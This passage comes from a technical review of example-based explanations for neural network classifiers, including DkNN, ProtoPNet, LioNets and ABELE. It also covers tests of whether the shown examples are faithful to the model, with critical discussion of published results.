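The prediction's credibility is the largest share, and its confidence is one minus the second-largest share. This comparison of an input with a calibration set is a form of conformal prediction, a general technique for measuring how well past data support a prediction.

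Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, the value Papernot and McDaniel used, so the query has 300 neighbours. If 270 are tree sparrows and 20 are house sparrows, the nonconformity is 30 for "tree sparrow" and 280 for "house sparrow". Suppose also that 450 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 30, and three have a nonconformity of at least 280. DkNN then predicts "tree sparrow" with a credibility of 450/750 = 0.6 and a confidence of 1 − 3/750 = 0.996. The calibration matters because neighbours at early layers often have the wrong label even for an easy image. A query loses credibility only if more of its neighbours than usual have a label other than the predicted one.

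DkNN was about as accurate as the networks it was built on: 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Its main benefit was on unfamiliar inputs. When the digit network was given images of letters, the average probability of its answers was 33%, while DkNN's average credibility was 6%. For a house-number network given images of animals and vehicles, the figures were 52% and 15%. The two scales aren't directly comparable. On familiar images, the networks' probabilities were mostly above 80%. Credibility ranks each image against others of the same kind, so it should average at least about 50% on familiar images, and 6% is still far below that.

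Papernot and McDaniel altered traffic-sign photographs slightly so that the network misread them. In the early layers, the neighbours of an altered sign had a wider mix of labels than those of a normal sign, and in later layers they converged on the wrong label. DkNN correctly classified 74.5% of the signs altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 3.0% for the network, but only 13.6% of those altered by the Basic Iterative Method, compared with 6.5% for the network.

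These attacks targeted the network, not the vote. In a further test, an attacker who knew about DkNN altered images to resemble another class at the first layer the method checks. This changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers. Papernot and McDaniel point out that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too, which makes some of these errors understandable. Still, the result for house numbers shows that agreement among the layers is not hard to fake.

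Papernot and McDaniel illustrate their explanations with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented the error as evidence of racial bias. The ten nearest basketball photographs showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest photographs in that class all showed white tennis players, mostly in white clothes on grass. They suggest that the ball contributed to the original label, possibly alongside skin colour.

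The crop is the better evidence because it tests the ball directly. The photographs came from searching the last hidden layer for examples of the class that an ordinary ResNet had already predicted, so they are a post-hoc explanation, not a DkNN vote. A DkNN explanation would include the 75 neighbours at each layer, more than anyone would look through. Checking every layer can help locate where a prediction goes wrong, but it doesn't show which feature of the image a layer responded to.

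### Training the network to compare

Training a network with an ordinary output layer does not specifically make its distances useful for voting. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) instead train the encoder and the comparison together. The 2024 version of their model, NN-kNN, compared the raw input features of every query with those of every stored case. The new version samples cases from each class and compares their activation vectors with the query's.

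Each stored case c has its own radius b_c and its own weight for every feature. If δⱼ is the distance between the query and the case on feature j, the case's raw activation is

a_c = b_c − Σⱼ w_{c,j} δⱼ.

A smooth function turns this into the case's activation, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a case identical to the query and close to 0 for one outside its radius. Each case adds its activation, multiplied by a learned case weight, to the score for its label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. To save memory, the model builds each case's feature weights from a few shared lists. With 128 features and four shared lists, each case needs four numbers of its own instead of 128.

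Because of the radius, a query far from all the training data activates few cases or none, whereas ordinary k-NN would still return k cases. But the most active case may not be the most similar. For example, a case at distance 2 with radius 3 is more active than one at distance 1 with radius 0.5. Someone shown the cases without their radii and weights would therefore miss part of the reason for the decision.

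The table shows the accuracy of NN-kNN and its competitors in percent, with 500 sampled cases per query for NN-kNN.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.9 | 87.5 |
| NN-kNN, trained together with its encoder | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| k-NN on the ordinary network's frozen encoder | 64.7 | 86.9 |
| NN-kNN on the same frozen encoder | 58.5 | 75.0 |

Training the parts together almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. With a frozen encoder, NN-kNN did worse than plain k-NN, which Ye and colleagues attribute to overfitting and to the small sample of cases. However, the ordinary network used for comparison had only two convolutional layers. Much larger networks do far better on CIFAR-10, and it is unclear whether NN-kNN would match them. Ye and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on the test images levelled off, which may have inflated the measured accuracy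 of all the trained models.

Some of its explanations are persuasive. For the film review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active case was "I loved this film", with an activation of 0.47. The next most active case, at 0.17, was a sarcastic negative review with no obvious connection to the query. Both contributed to the prediction, so leaving out the second would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Ye and colleagues have not yet formally tested how well people can interpret the cases.

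### Matching patches

A whole-image distance doesn't show which parts of two photographs match. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an ibex, a wild goat, that k-NN labelled "parachute" because the stored parachute images also had clouds and blue sky in the background. The researchers built two classifiers that compare patches of images. Both start with the 50 nearest images from the ordinary k-NN search, re-rank them by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and choose the label by a vote among the top 20.

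Both classifiers divide each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, but they find the pairs differently. EMD-Corr compares all 49 × 49 pairs and calculates how to move the content of one image onto the other with the least total work (the Earth Mover's Distance). The five pairs with the most content moved between them determine the score. CHM-Corr first uses a separate network to find the patch in the stored image that corresponds to each patch of the query. It then keeps the query patches that resemble the stored image as a whole, and adds up the five highest cosine similarities between these patches and their corresponding patches in the stored image.

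On ImageNet, EMD-Corr was 74.93% accurate and CHM-Corr 74.40%, about the same as k-NN. They did slightly better than k-NN on the adversarial patches (59.43% and 59.86%) and the sketches (25.36% and 25.61%), but worse on birds (84.98% and 83.27%, against 85.46% for k-NN). Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that compared five body parts taken from bird guides: the beak, neck, right wing, right foot and tail. It was only 81.54% accurate. A person would find those comparisons easy to follow, but the encoder apparently uses information that they leave out.

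The five pairs show a viewer much more than five whole photographs do, and people in a user study found them more useful. But the pairs still leave out part of the decision. The first search uses the whole image, so a cloudy background can keep every ibex out of the 50 candidates before the classifier compares any patches. The vector for a patch in a late convolutional layer also depends on pixels well outside that patch, so a box drawn around a goat's horn may mark a match that is partly due to the sky.

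### ProtoPNet's learned parts

Instead of searching thousands of photographs, a network can learn a small set of typical parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which represents each bird species by ten prototypes. Each prototype is a vector that stands for a part such as a head or a wing. For a new photograph, the network works as follows:

1. The encoder divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and produces a vector for each patch.
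2. The network measures the Euclidean distance d between every patch and every prototype, and converts it to a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.02 gives 3.9, and an exact match gives 9.2. In a published example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype that matched its head and 4.4 to one that matched its wing.

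Training starts by fixing the output weights at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The encoder and prototypes are then trained together. One term in the loss pulls some patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. Next, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that the prototype can be shown as part of a real image. Finally, the program retrains the output weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. This reduces reasoning of the form "it is a tree sparrow because it isn't a house sparrow".

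Chen and colleagues prove that replacing prototypes with real patches won't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species has a large enough lead. The guarantee is loose, because with ten prototypes per species their formula requires a lead of at least 14 points.

On the CUB birds, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 points above to 3.5 points below that of ordinary networks with the same encoder. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. Chen and colleagues stress that classification uses these explanations, unlike post hoc ones. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the output layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts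 of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but not that the prototypes are meaningful.

### When matching parts do not look alike

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a person can understand ProtoPNet only if the network treats patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition.

To find patches that match for the network but not for people, they changed the pixels of a bird photograph by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes so that a prototype of a bird's head would match a different place, such as the stomach. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each, and counted a photograph as a success if the match moved for at least one prototype. The success rate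 was 99.5% with the ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

To find images that look alike to people but not to the network, they compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves barely visible artefacts. With the ResNet-18 encoder, the network was 80.2% accurate when test photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% accurate on the uncompressed originals. Photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so if the network was about 80% accurate on those, its accuracy on the species it had seen compressed must have fallen to around 10%. The network had evidently learned to use the compression, yet its explanations showed heads and wings. This is the more worrying result because such a shortcut doesn't require an attacker. A hospital could create one by accident if it collected scans from two machines.

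Both problems have partial remedies. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks on adversarially altered images, the success rate of the stomach experiment fell to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Randomly compressing half of all training images worked better against the JPEG problem, raising accuracy on the originals to 76.3% and making the similarities less erratic. However, the developer has to know about the shortcut in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are often useful.

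*Birds look like cars* (2025) took the objection further by replacing the bird prototypes of a related network, ProtoViT, with images of cars. After fine-tuning, the network still classified birds with little loss of accuracy, except in the smallest of three versions. One prototype seemed to match cars and birds by their orange colour. The paper concludes that such a network only "looks like" it is interpretable. Because the replacement was deliberate, the result isn't evidence that normal training produces meaningless prototypes, but it does show that prototypes aren't necessarily meaningful to a viewer just because a network uses them to classify accurately.

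Even meaningful prototypes may not justify the decision if the viewer sees only a few of them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives an example of a small ProtoPNet in which the most active prototype does not by itself establish the predicted class, because less active ones also matter. If the best tree sparrow prototype adds 6 points, for instance, the viewer still can't infer the prediction without knowing how many points the house sparrow prototypes add. The paper therefore proposes explanations with a formal guarantee that the facts shown are sufficient for the prediction, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the approach to networks that measure similarity in other ways. This guarantee concerns the prototype scores, so it does not make the encoder's similarities match human ones.

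Other methods try to make the parts easier to recognise. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation to confine each comparison to an object part, such as the head, because ProtoPNet's heat maps can spread across the image without marking a clear feature. The method depends on the quality of the segmentation, which the paper reports as a difficulty. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes to suit each query. On two automatic measures of visual similarity, its prototypes were on average 17% closer to the queries than those of the best competitor. The paper describes human judgements as ideal but not feasible, and uses these measures instead.

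*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) deals with the information that leaks into a patch from the rest of the image. Its classifier computes each part's vector using only the patches in that part. Part k then adds

s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_{c,k}) − 1)

to the score for species c, where f_k is the part's vector, P_{c,k} is the species' prototype for that part, w_k is the share of the bird that the part covers, and s is a learned scale. A perfect match adds zero and anything less costs points. If s is 10 and the head covers a fifth of the bird, a cosine of 0.9 with the tree sparrow head costs tree sparrow 0.2 points, and a cosine of 0.6 with the house sparrow head costs house sparrow 0.8. The head therefore favours tree sparrow by 0.6 points. Similar terms cover pairs of parts, and together they add up exactly to the score.

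This justifies saying that the head contributed 0.6 points, whereas ProtoPNet's boxes and heat maps don't guarantee that such a claim is accurate. The vector for the head still comes from an opaque encoder, so the 0.6 points could reflect the chestnut crown or the compression of the image file.

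## Generating artificial neighbours to map the local decision boundary

A training set contains only birds that someone photographed, so the house sparrow nearest to the query may differ from it in pose, light and background as well as in its cheek. The decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes from one label to the other, could lie anywhere between the two photographs. A program could instead generate versions of the query with progressively fainter cheek spots and have the network label each one. The boundary would lie between the last version labelled "tree sparrow" and the first labelled "house sparrow".

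### Altering the input or altering the vector

The simplest way to make neighbours is to alter the input. LIME, a widely used explanation method, deletes random words from a text or hides random patches of an image, has the network label the altered copies, and fits a linear model to the results. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021) point out in *LIONETS* that a six-word sentence has only 2⁶ = 64 such copies, so a sample of 5,000 consists almost entirely of repeats. For images, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) object in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* that hiding patches ignores how pixels relate to one another and doesn't produce meaningful images. If a network was trained on photographs of whole birds, its response to a bird with a grey square over its head may reveal little about how it treats real photographs.

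Changing individual pixels slightly can flip a network's prediction even when the changes are too small to see. The closest image across the boundary may therefore look identical to the query, leaving the viewer with nothing to compare.

The alternative is to alter an internal vector and turn the result back into an input with a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct inputs from their vectors. Because the decoder has learned to produce outputs that resemble its training data, a small change to the vector tends to yield a different word or a differently shaped bird. However, a vector unlike any the decoder was trained on can still decode to nonsense.

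Mollas and colleagues also argue that distances between inputs are misleading. In a toy network with six inputs and four hidden units, LIME produced a neighbour at a distance of 0.38 from the query, but to two decimal places the hidden vectors differed only by 0.01 in one unit. They concede that such a neighbour may be useful. It shows that the network ignores the difference between the inputs, but a neighbourhood made up only of such neighbours would never reach the boundary.

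### LioNets

LioNets, the method that Mollas and colleagues propose, makes its neighbours in the classifier's own last hidden layer:

1. Run the query through the network and record its activation vector at that layer.
2. For each unit, make three copies of the vector that differ from it only in that unit. The added random noise has a spread equal to, half of, or twice the unit's standard deviation over the training set. Keep the new value within the range seen in training.
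3. If more neighbours are needed, change random groups of units at once, using the weak noise. Mollas and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 neighbours.
4. Decode every altered vector into an input, and have the network predict a probability for it.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the decoded inputs, giving more weight to neighbours closer to the query in the hidden layer.

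The explanation is the list of the linear model's coefficients, one for each input feature. The neighbours are used only to produce this list, so the user need not see them. For text, the list can include words that are not in the query, because the decoder may add them. Mollas and colleagues call these counterfactual words. For instance, the list might indicate that adding "prize" to a harmless message would push the prediction towards "spam", which deleting words could not show.

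A poor decoder can't cause a wrong label, because the network labels the decoded input and not the altered vector. But the neighbour may end up in the wrong place, since the network may map the decoded input to a different vector from the one LioNets created. The decoder also has to fill in any details that the last hidden layer has lost, which could be a serious problem for photographs. The experiments covered only text and time series. Mollas and colleagues found decoders easy to build for time series and for texts represented by weighted word counts, but much harder for texts represented by word vectors.

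They compared LioNets with LIME and with Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input feature by the gradient of the output. The table gives two of their measures on validation data, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of untruthful feature scores, where changing the feature doesn't change the output as the score implies. The second is the average gap between the linear model's output and the network's.

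| Task | Untruthful: LIME | Untruthful: LioNets | Untruthful: Gradient×Input | Gap: LIME | Gap: LioNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 21.6% | 19.5% | **3.0%** | 0.0130 | **0.0001** |
| Hate speech | **46.3%** | 48.5% | – | 0.0260 | **0.0021** |
| Time series, two classes | 36.0% | 34.6% | **26.0%** | 0.0651 | **0.0014** |
| Time series, numerical output | 41.2% | 47.2% | **24.3%** | 0.0488 | **0.0162** |

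Mollas and colleagues conclude that LioNets can give more precise and truthful explanations than other techniques. Its linear model fits the network's output much more closely than LIME's does, although this may be partly because the output hardly varied among the neighbours. LioNets' explanations were more truthful than LIME's on two tasks and less truthful on two. Gradient×Input, which needs no neighbours, was more truthful than both wherever the researchers tested it.

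### ABELE

ABELE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, shows the generated examples to the user. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works for models that aren't neural networks. A separate adversarial autoencoder generates the neighbours. Its encoder compresses each image into a short vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from random vectors drawn from a chosen distribution, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. As a result, random vectors from that distribution should usually decode to plausible images.

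An explanation then takes five steps:

1. Encode the query. Guidotti and colleagues used vectors of only 4 numbers for MNIST digits, 8 for Fashion-MNIST clothing and 16 for CIFAR-10.
2. Look for nearby vectors with a genetic search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps those that score best. The search collects some vectors whose images get the query's label and some whose images get another.
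3. Check each vector with the discriminator, which must give it a validity score of at least 0.5. Decode the valid ones and have the classifier label the images.
4. Train a decision tree to predict these labels from the vectors. The query's path through the tree gives a rule for its label. The path to a different label that breaks the fewest conditions of this rule gives a counterfactual rule.
5. Generate new vectors that satisfy the rules, check them with the discriminator and decode them.

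Images that satisfy the query's rule are exemplars, and those that satisfy a counterfactual rule are counterexemplars. The user sees these images because the rules are unreadable. In one later application, the rule for a mole began "dimension 7 is above −1.01 and dimension 99 is at most 0.07", and a value of −1.01 or less in dimension 7 changed the diagnosis to a type of skin cancer.

For a handwritten 9, the exemplars included a digit that looked much like a 4 but still had a closed loop. In one counterexemplar, the top of the loop was open, and the classifier labelled it a 4. In another, the lower part was too thin, and the classifier labelled it a 7. ABELE also computes the median difference between the query and its exemplars at each pixel. It plots these differences as a heat map, which shows where the image could change and keep the same label.

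The tree's rules explain the classifier only if the tree imitates it well. Guidotti and colleagues found that the tree imitated a random forest better than LIME's linear model did. With a neural network, the tree did slightly worse than LIME's model, but its results varied less between queries. Step 5 checks the final images against the tree's rule and the discriminator, but not against the classifier. The tree may be wrong, so a developer should have the classifier label every image before showing it.

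Guidotti and colleagues gave the examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier, as a substitute for testing them on people, and measured how well it labelled new images. With up to four examples, the classifier did better using ABELE's than using real images chosen by two standard methods, but this advantage disappeared with more examples. The test shows that ABELE's images are typical of their classes, but this is weak evidence that they explain the prediction.

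### A neighbourhood in another network's space

LioNets alters the classifier's vectors, while ABELE builds its neighbourhood in the autoencoder's representation space. The autoencoder learns to rebuild images, so it has to record whatever takes up many pixels, such as the background and the outline of the bird. The classifier learns to separate species and may discard most of that information. Two photographs close together in the autoencoder's space can therefore be far apart in the classifier's, and vice versa.

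The classifier still assigns the labels, so the label "house sparrow" on a counterexemplar reflects the classifier's behaviour, whichever space the image came from. But the label doesn't show that the counterexemplar is near the query in the classifier's representation, or that the classifier would treat the two as similar cases.

The separation can also hide the real reason for a prediction. Suppose the bird network relies on the black cheek spot, which covers a few pixels, and the autoencoder blurs it away. The spot will then not vary among the generated neighbours. The counterexemplars will differ from the query in some other way, such as crown colour, and the viewer will attribute the prediction to the crown. The risk grows with the autoencoder's errors. On CIFAR-10, its reconstruction error was 20 on its training images and 45 on new ones, apparently on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

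Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, deliberately kept the two networks separate. The networks had different training objectives, and the researchers wanted to show that the method could work without the classifier's training data. Not needing that data helps an outside auditor, but a developer with full access to the classifier could at least pass the generated images through it and measure how far their activation vectors lie from the query's.

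### A trial with skin lesions

The same researchers adapted ABELE to a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight types, including melanoma. They trained the classifier on images from a public collection of 25,331, and it averaged 83.8% accuracy across the types on images they had set aside. Their first autoencoder suffered from mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few images. They overcame this partly by starting with images of 7 × 7 pixels and adding layers until the autoencoder could handle 224 × 224, encoding each image as a vector of 256 numbers.

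Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, then surveyed 156 people. Almost all had a scientific background, and about a quarter had studied medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten cases with four tasks each:

1. Choose between two possible diagnoses for an unlabelled image, with the help of two exemplars and two counterexemplars.
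2. Look at an image with the classifier's diagnosis and rate one's confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. Rate it again after seeing ABELE's explanation.
4. Rate how much the examples helped and how far one trusts them.

In the first task, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, and those with medical training 91%. Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help, especially for experts. But every participant saw the examples, so we can't tell how well they would have done without them.

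Average confidence rose from 67.7 to 77.1 after the explanation. In the sixth case, the researchers deliberately included a wrong diagnosis, with examples that supported it. The table compares that case with the average of the other nine, which was calculated from the published ratings.

| Participants | Diagnosis | Confidence before | Confidence after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Correct (nine cases) | 73.2 | 80.7 | 7.5 |
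| | Wrong (one case) | 39.2 | 61.8 | 22.6 |
| Non-experts | Correct (nine cases) | 68.9 | 77.1 | 8.1 |
| | Wrong (one case) | 54.4 | 76.3 | 21.9 |

Both groups initially doubted the wrong diagnosis, but the explanation removed much of that doubt. Afterwards, non-experts were almost as confident in that diagnosis as in the correct ones. Metta and colleagues present the overall rise in confidence as a benefit, but confidence rose most for the one wrong diagnosis, where it should have fallen. A single case is weak evidence, and low initial ratings leave more room to rise. Even so, the result is what one would expect, since ABELE generates exemplars to match the classifier's label whether or not that label is right.

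The experts' average confidence fell from 78 in the first five cases to 64 in the last four, which Metta and colleagues attribute to the bad advice in between. The later cases may also have been harder. Both groups found exemplars more helpful than counterexemplars, perhaps because a counterexemplar rules out only one of eight possible diagnoses.

### Exploring the neighbourhood by hand

A person can also inspect the generated neighbours directly, without a tree or linear model in between. In *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods*, a variational autoencoder, which also learns to generate images from short vectors, moves the query's vector along each of its dimensions. The classifier labels every decoded image, and the screen colours the images by label, so the boundary appears as a change of colour. The user then has three ways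 to explore:

- choose the dimensions that seem interesting and set how large each step should be;
- combine two dimensions in a grid, with small steps to zoom in on the boundary or large ones to zoom out;
- follow a path of gradually changing images, from the nearest real example of the correct class, through the query, to the nearest real example of the class that the model predicted.

In one example, the classifier mistook a 4 for a 9. Three dimensions turned 4s into 9s by changing the sharpness of the loop, its size, or the straightness of a line. The paper suggests from the grids that an open loop at the top helps the classifier recognise a 4, while rounded lines mislead it. In another example, a path from sandals to ankle boots suggested why the classifier had mistaken a boot-shaped sandal for a boot.

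Omitting the simple model removes one source of error, because every colour on the screen shows the classifier's own prediction. Users must then do all the interpretation themselves, and the paper offers case studies but no user study. The paper also acknowledges that the autoencoder loses detail and that one dimension often changes several features at once. If a step both opens a loop and straightens a line, for example, the user can't tell which change altered the label. The method also shares ABELE's main weakness, because its autoencoder is separate from the classifier.

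### Diffusion models

More recent methods generate images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Most aim to produce a single counterfactual image, a minimally changed version of the query that gets a different label, rather than a whole neighbourhood. They also use the classifier more directly than ABELE does. DiME, an early example, uses the classifier's gradients to steer the removal of noise towards the desired label.

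*FiRe* (2026) reviews the difficulties. The classifier needs clean images, but the diffusion model works on noisy ones, so DiME must repeatedly remove all the remaining noise to get the classifier's prediction. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step, which is faster but can make the gradients unstable. RCSB limits changes to fixed regions, which may not be the ones that matter for the prediction. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions can change.

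Following an ordinary classifier's gradients can lead to the invisible changes described earlier, so some methods rely on a second classifier trained to resist them. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, do without the second classifier. They first locate the important region with a heat map, then combine a pruned version of the original classifier's gradient with a diffusion model.

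*DifCluE* (2025) is the closest in aim to ABELE's varied counterexemplars. It groups the vectors of a class into clusters and generates a counterfactual for each cluster, because a class may contain several distinct kinds of image. For example, a house sparrow class contains grey-crowned males and plain brown females, so a counterfactual for a tree sparrow image could show either.

Realistic images make these explanations more convincing, but not necessarily more faithful. If a fainter cheek spot is enough to change the label, a diffusion model that has learned what house sparrows look like may also repaint the crown grey. The viewer can't tell that only the cheek spot mattered. Confining the changes to a small region reduces this risk. A developer could also undo each change separately and check whether the label changes back.

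*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation. The classifier predicts through a layer of concepts that people can understand, and the user switches a concept on or off to see how the image changes. A hospital that already uses a different classifier would have to replace it to use this method.

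## Tests of whether the examples reflect the model's reasoning

For most of the methods so far, the evidence comes from their inventors, who often chose a measure that suits the method. Hanawa and colleagues ran the same three tests on 14 relevance metrics, using six datasets of images, texts and tables. For each test, they trained a model ten times and tried 500 queries each time. Failing any of the tests is a reason to avoid a metric, but they are only minimum requirements, so a metric that passes all three isn't necessarily good.

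### Three minimum requirements

1. Model randomisation. Rank all the training examples by their relevance to the query, first using the trained network and then using a network with random weights. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same order, should be close to 0.
2. Identical class. The top-ranked example should have the label that the network predicts for the query.
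3. Identical subclass. Merge the dataset's classes at random into two large ones and train a network on those. For a query that this network classifies correctly, the top-ranked example should come from the query's original class. If cats and frogs both belong to the first large class, a cat should still get a cat.

The table shows nine of the 14 metrics. The last two columns give the share of queries that passed, averaged over the experiments.

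| Relevance metric | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
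| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | **0.996** | **0.753** |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only metric that they consider to have done well on all three tests.

The randomisation test checks faithfulness by comparing the examples a metric selects for a trained network with those it selects once the weights are randomised. A distance between raw inputs always fails because it ignores the network. But passing shows only that the ranking of examples depends on the network's weights. A program that always showed the training photographs with the highest loss, whatever the query, would pass, because randomising the weights would change which photographs those were. Influence functions passed too, yet for 63% of queries their top example had a different label from the prediction. A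 random network is also so different from a trained one that a metric can tell them apart without distinguishing a network that relies on a sparrow's plumage from one that relies on a feeder in the photograph.

Hanawa and colleagues present the other two tests as checks of plausibility. They argue that someone told "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will assume the model has made an error. They cite psychological research in which people who had seen an algorithm make errors tended to ignore it afterwards. For the subclass test, they accept that some users would find a frog a reasonable explanation for calling a cat an animal, but they argue that people group animals differently, so only another cat would satisfy every user.

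The class test favours gradient cosine because its formula includes the labels. The subclass test is more informative, because the network never sees the original classes. When Hanawa and colleagues compared only the prediction errors, which carry the label information, the subclass score fell to about chance. The rest of the gradient must therefore account for gradient cosine's subclass score of 0.753.

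Even so, a subclass score isn't evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. Raw-input distance scored 0.644, slightly more than last-layer cosine, even though it doesn't use the network. And if a network trained on the merged classes places a cat next to a frog, the frog is the faithful answer, although it lowers the score. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their networks captured the subclasses, much as Yang and colleagues found with paired CIFAR-10 classes. This makes it possible for the examples to match in subclass, but it doesn't show that the difference between cats and frogs is necessary for the network's decision.

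### Why long vectors win

Influence functions and dot products score poorly because they favor examples with long vectors. For a given query, the ranking depends on the length of the example's vector times its cosine with the query's vector. A typical tree sparrow with length 1 and cosine 0.9 gets 0.9. An outlier with length 20 ranks higher, with 1.0, even if its vector points in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine of only 0.05.

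Influence functions are also dot products, but of gradients rescaled using the Hessian. In the CIFAR-10 network, influence functions and the gradient dot product selected only the few training images with very long vectors, so the same images came first for queries from different classes. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes this problem, which is why relative influence scored 0.779 on the class test and ordinary influence scored only 0.372.

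### Planting the reason

A test of faithfulness is easier to interpret if the researchers know why the network made its prediction. To create such a case, Yolcu and colleagues add the same artificial change to some training images of one class, so that the network learns to associate the change with that class. They then make the same change to test images from all the other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the first class. The network is evidently relying on the change, so the most relevant training example should be one of the altered images. A method that chose at random would pick an altered image about 3% of the time.

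This test resembles the case of the tree sparrows on the feeder, except that the researchers planted the shortcut. The test is weaker because the altered query and the altered training images also look alike. If the change is conspicuous, comparing raw pixels might find the right images without using the network, so it makes sense to combine this test with randomisation. A method that detects one planted shortcut may still miss the subtler ones that networks learn from ordinary data.

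### Removing the neighbours

If the neighbours are the reason for a prediction, a network trained without them should predict something else, or at least be less certain. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested this on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 500 queries, they found the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest training images in the last layer, removed them and retrained the network from scratch. They did the same with the highest-influence images for 100 queries. The table shows the percentage of queries whose predicted label changed.

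| Images removed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, most influential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information for the network to learn the same thing. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing the 20 frogs most similar to the query still leaves 4,980. The removal test measures whether particular examples are necessary, but redundant examples may each be unnecessary even if the prediction depends on the group as a whole. Even with a k-NN vote, which decides by counting stored texts, Su and colleagues typically had to remove dozens or hundreds of texts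 to change the result.

Redundancy explains why the effect doesn't grow, but not why removing a single image out of 50,000 changed more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 predictions. Most of these changes were probably noise. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two networks trained on identical data predict different labels for some queries. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained the network without removing anything, so we can't tell how many of the predictions would have changed anyway.

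The changes in loss also point to noise. If the neighbours had supported the CIFAR-10 predictions, removing them should have increased the loss on the query, but the average loss fell for every number of neighbours removed, and the loss rose on only about three in ten queries. On MNIST, the average loss rose by 0.009 after removing one neighbour and 0.034 after removing 20, but a few queries had a large effect on these averages. With five neighbours removed, the average rose by 0.019, but it would have fallen slightly without one query whose loss rose by 11.1.

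The comparison with influence functions is weaker still. To save time, Yadav and Chaudhuri looked for influential images in a sample of only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the most influential image in the whole training set had a 2% chance of being included. They suspect this is why the two methods gave such similar results. If most of the label changes were noise, we would expect similar results from almost any choice of images.

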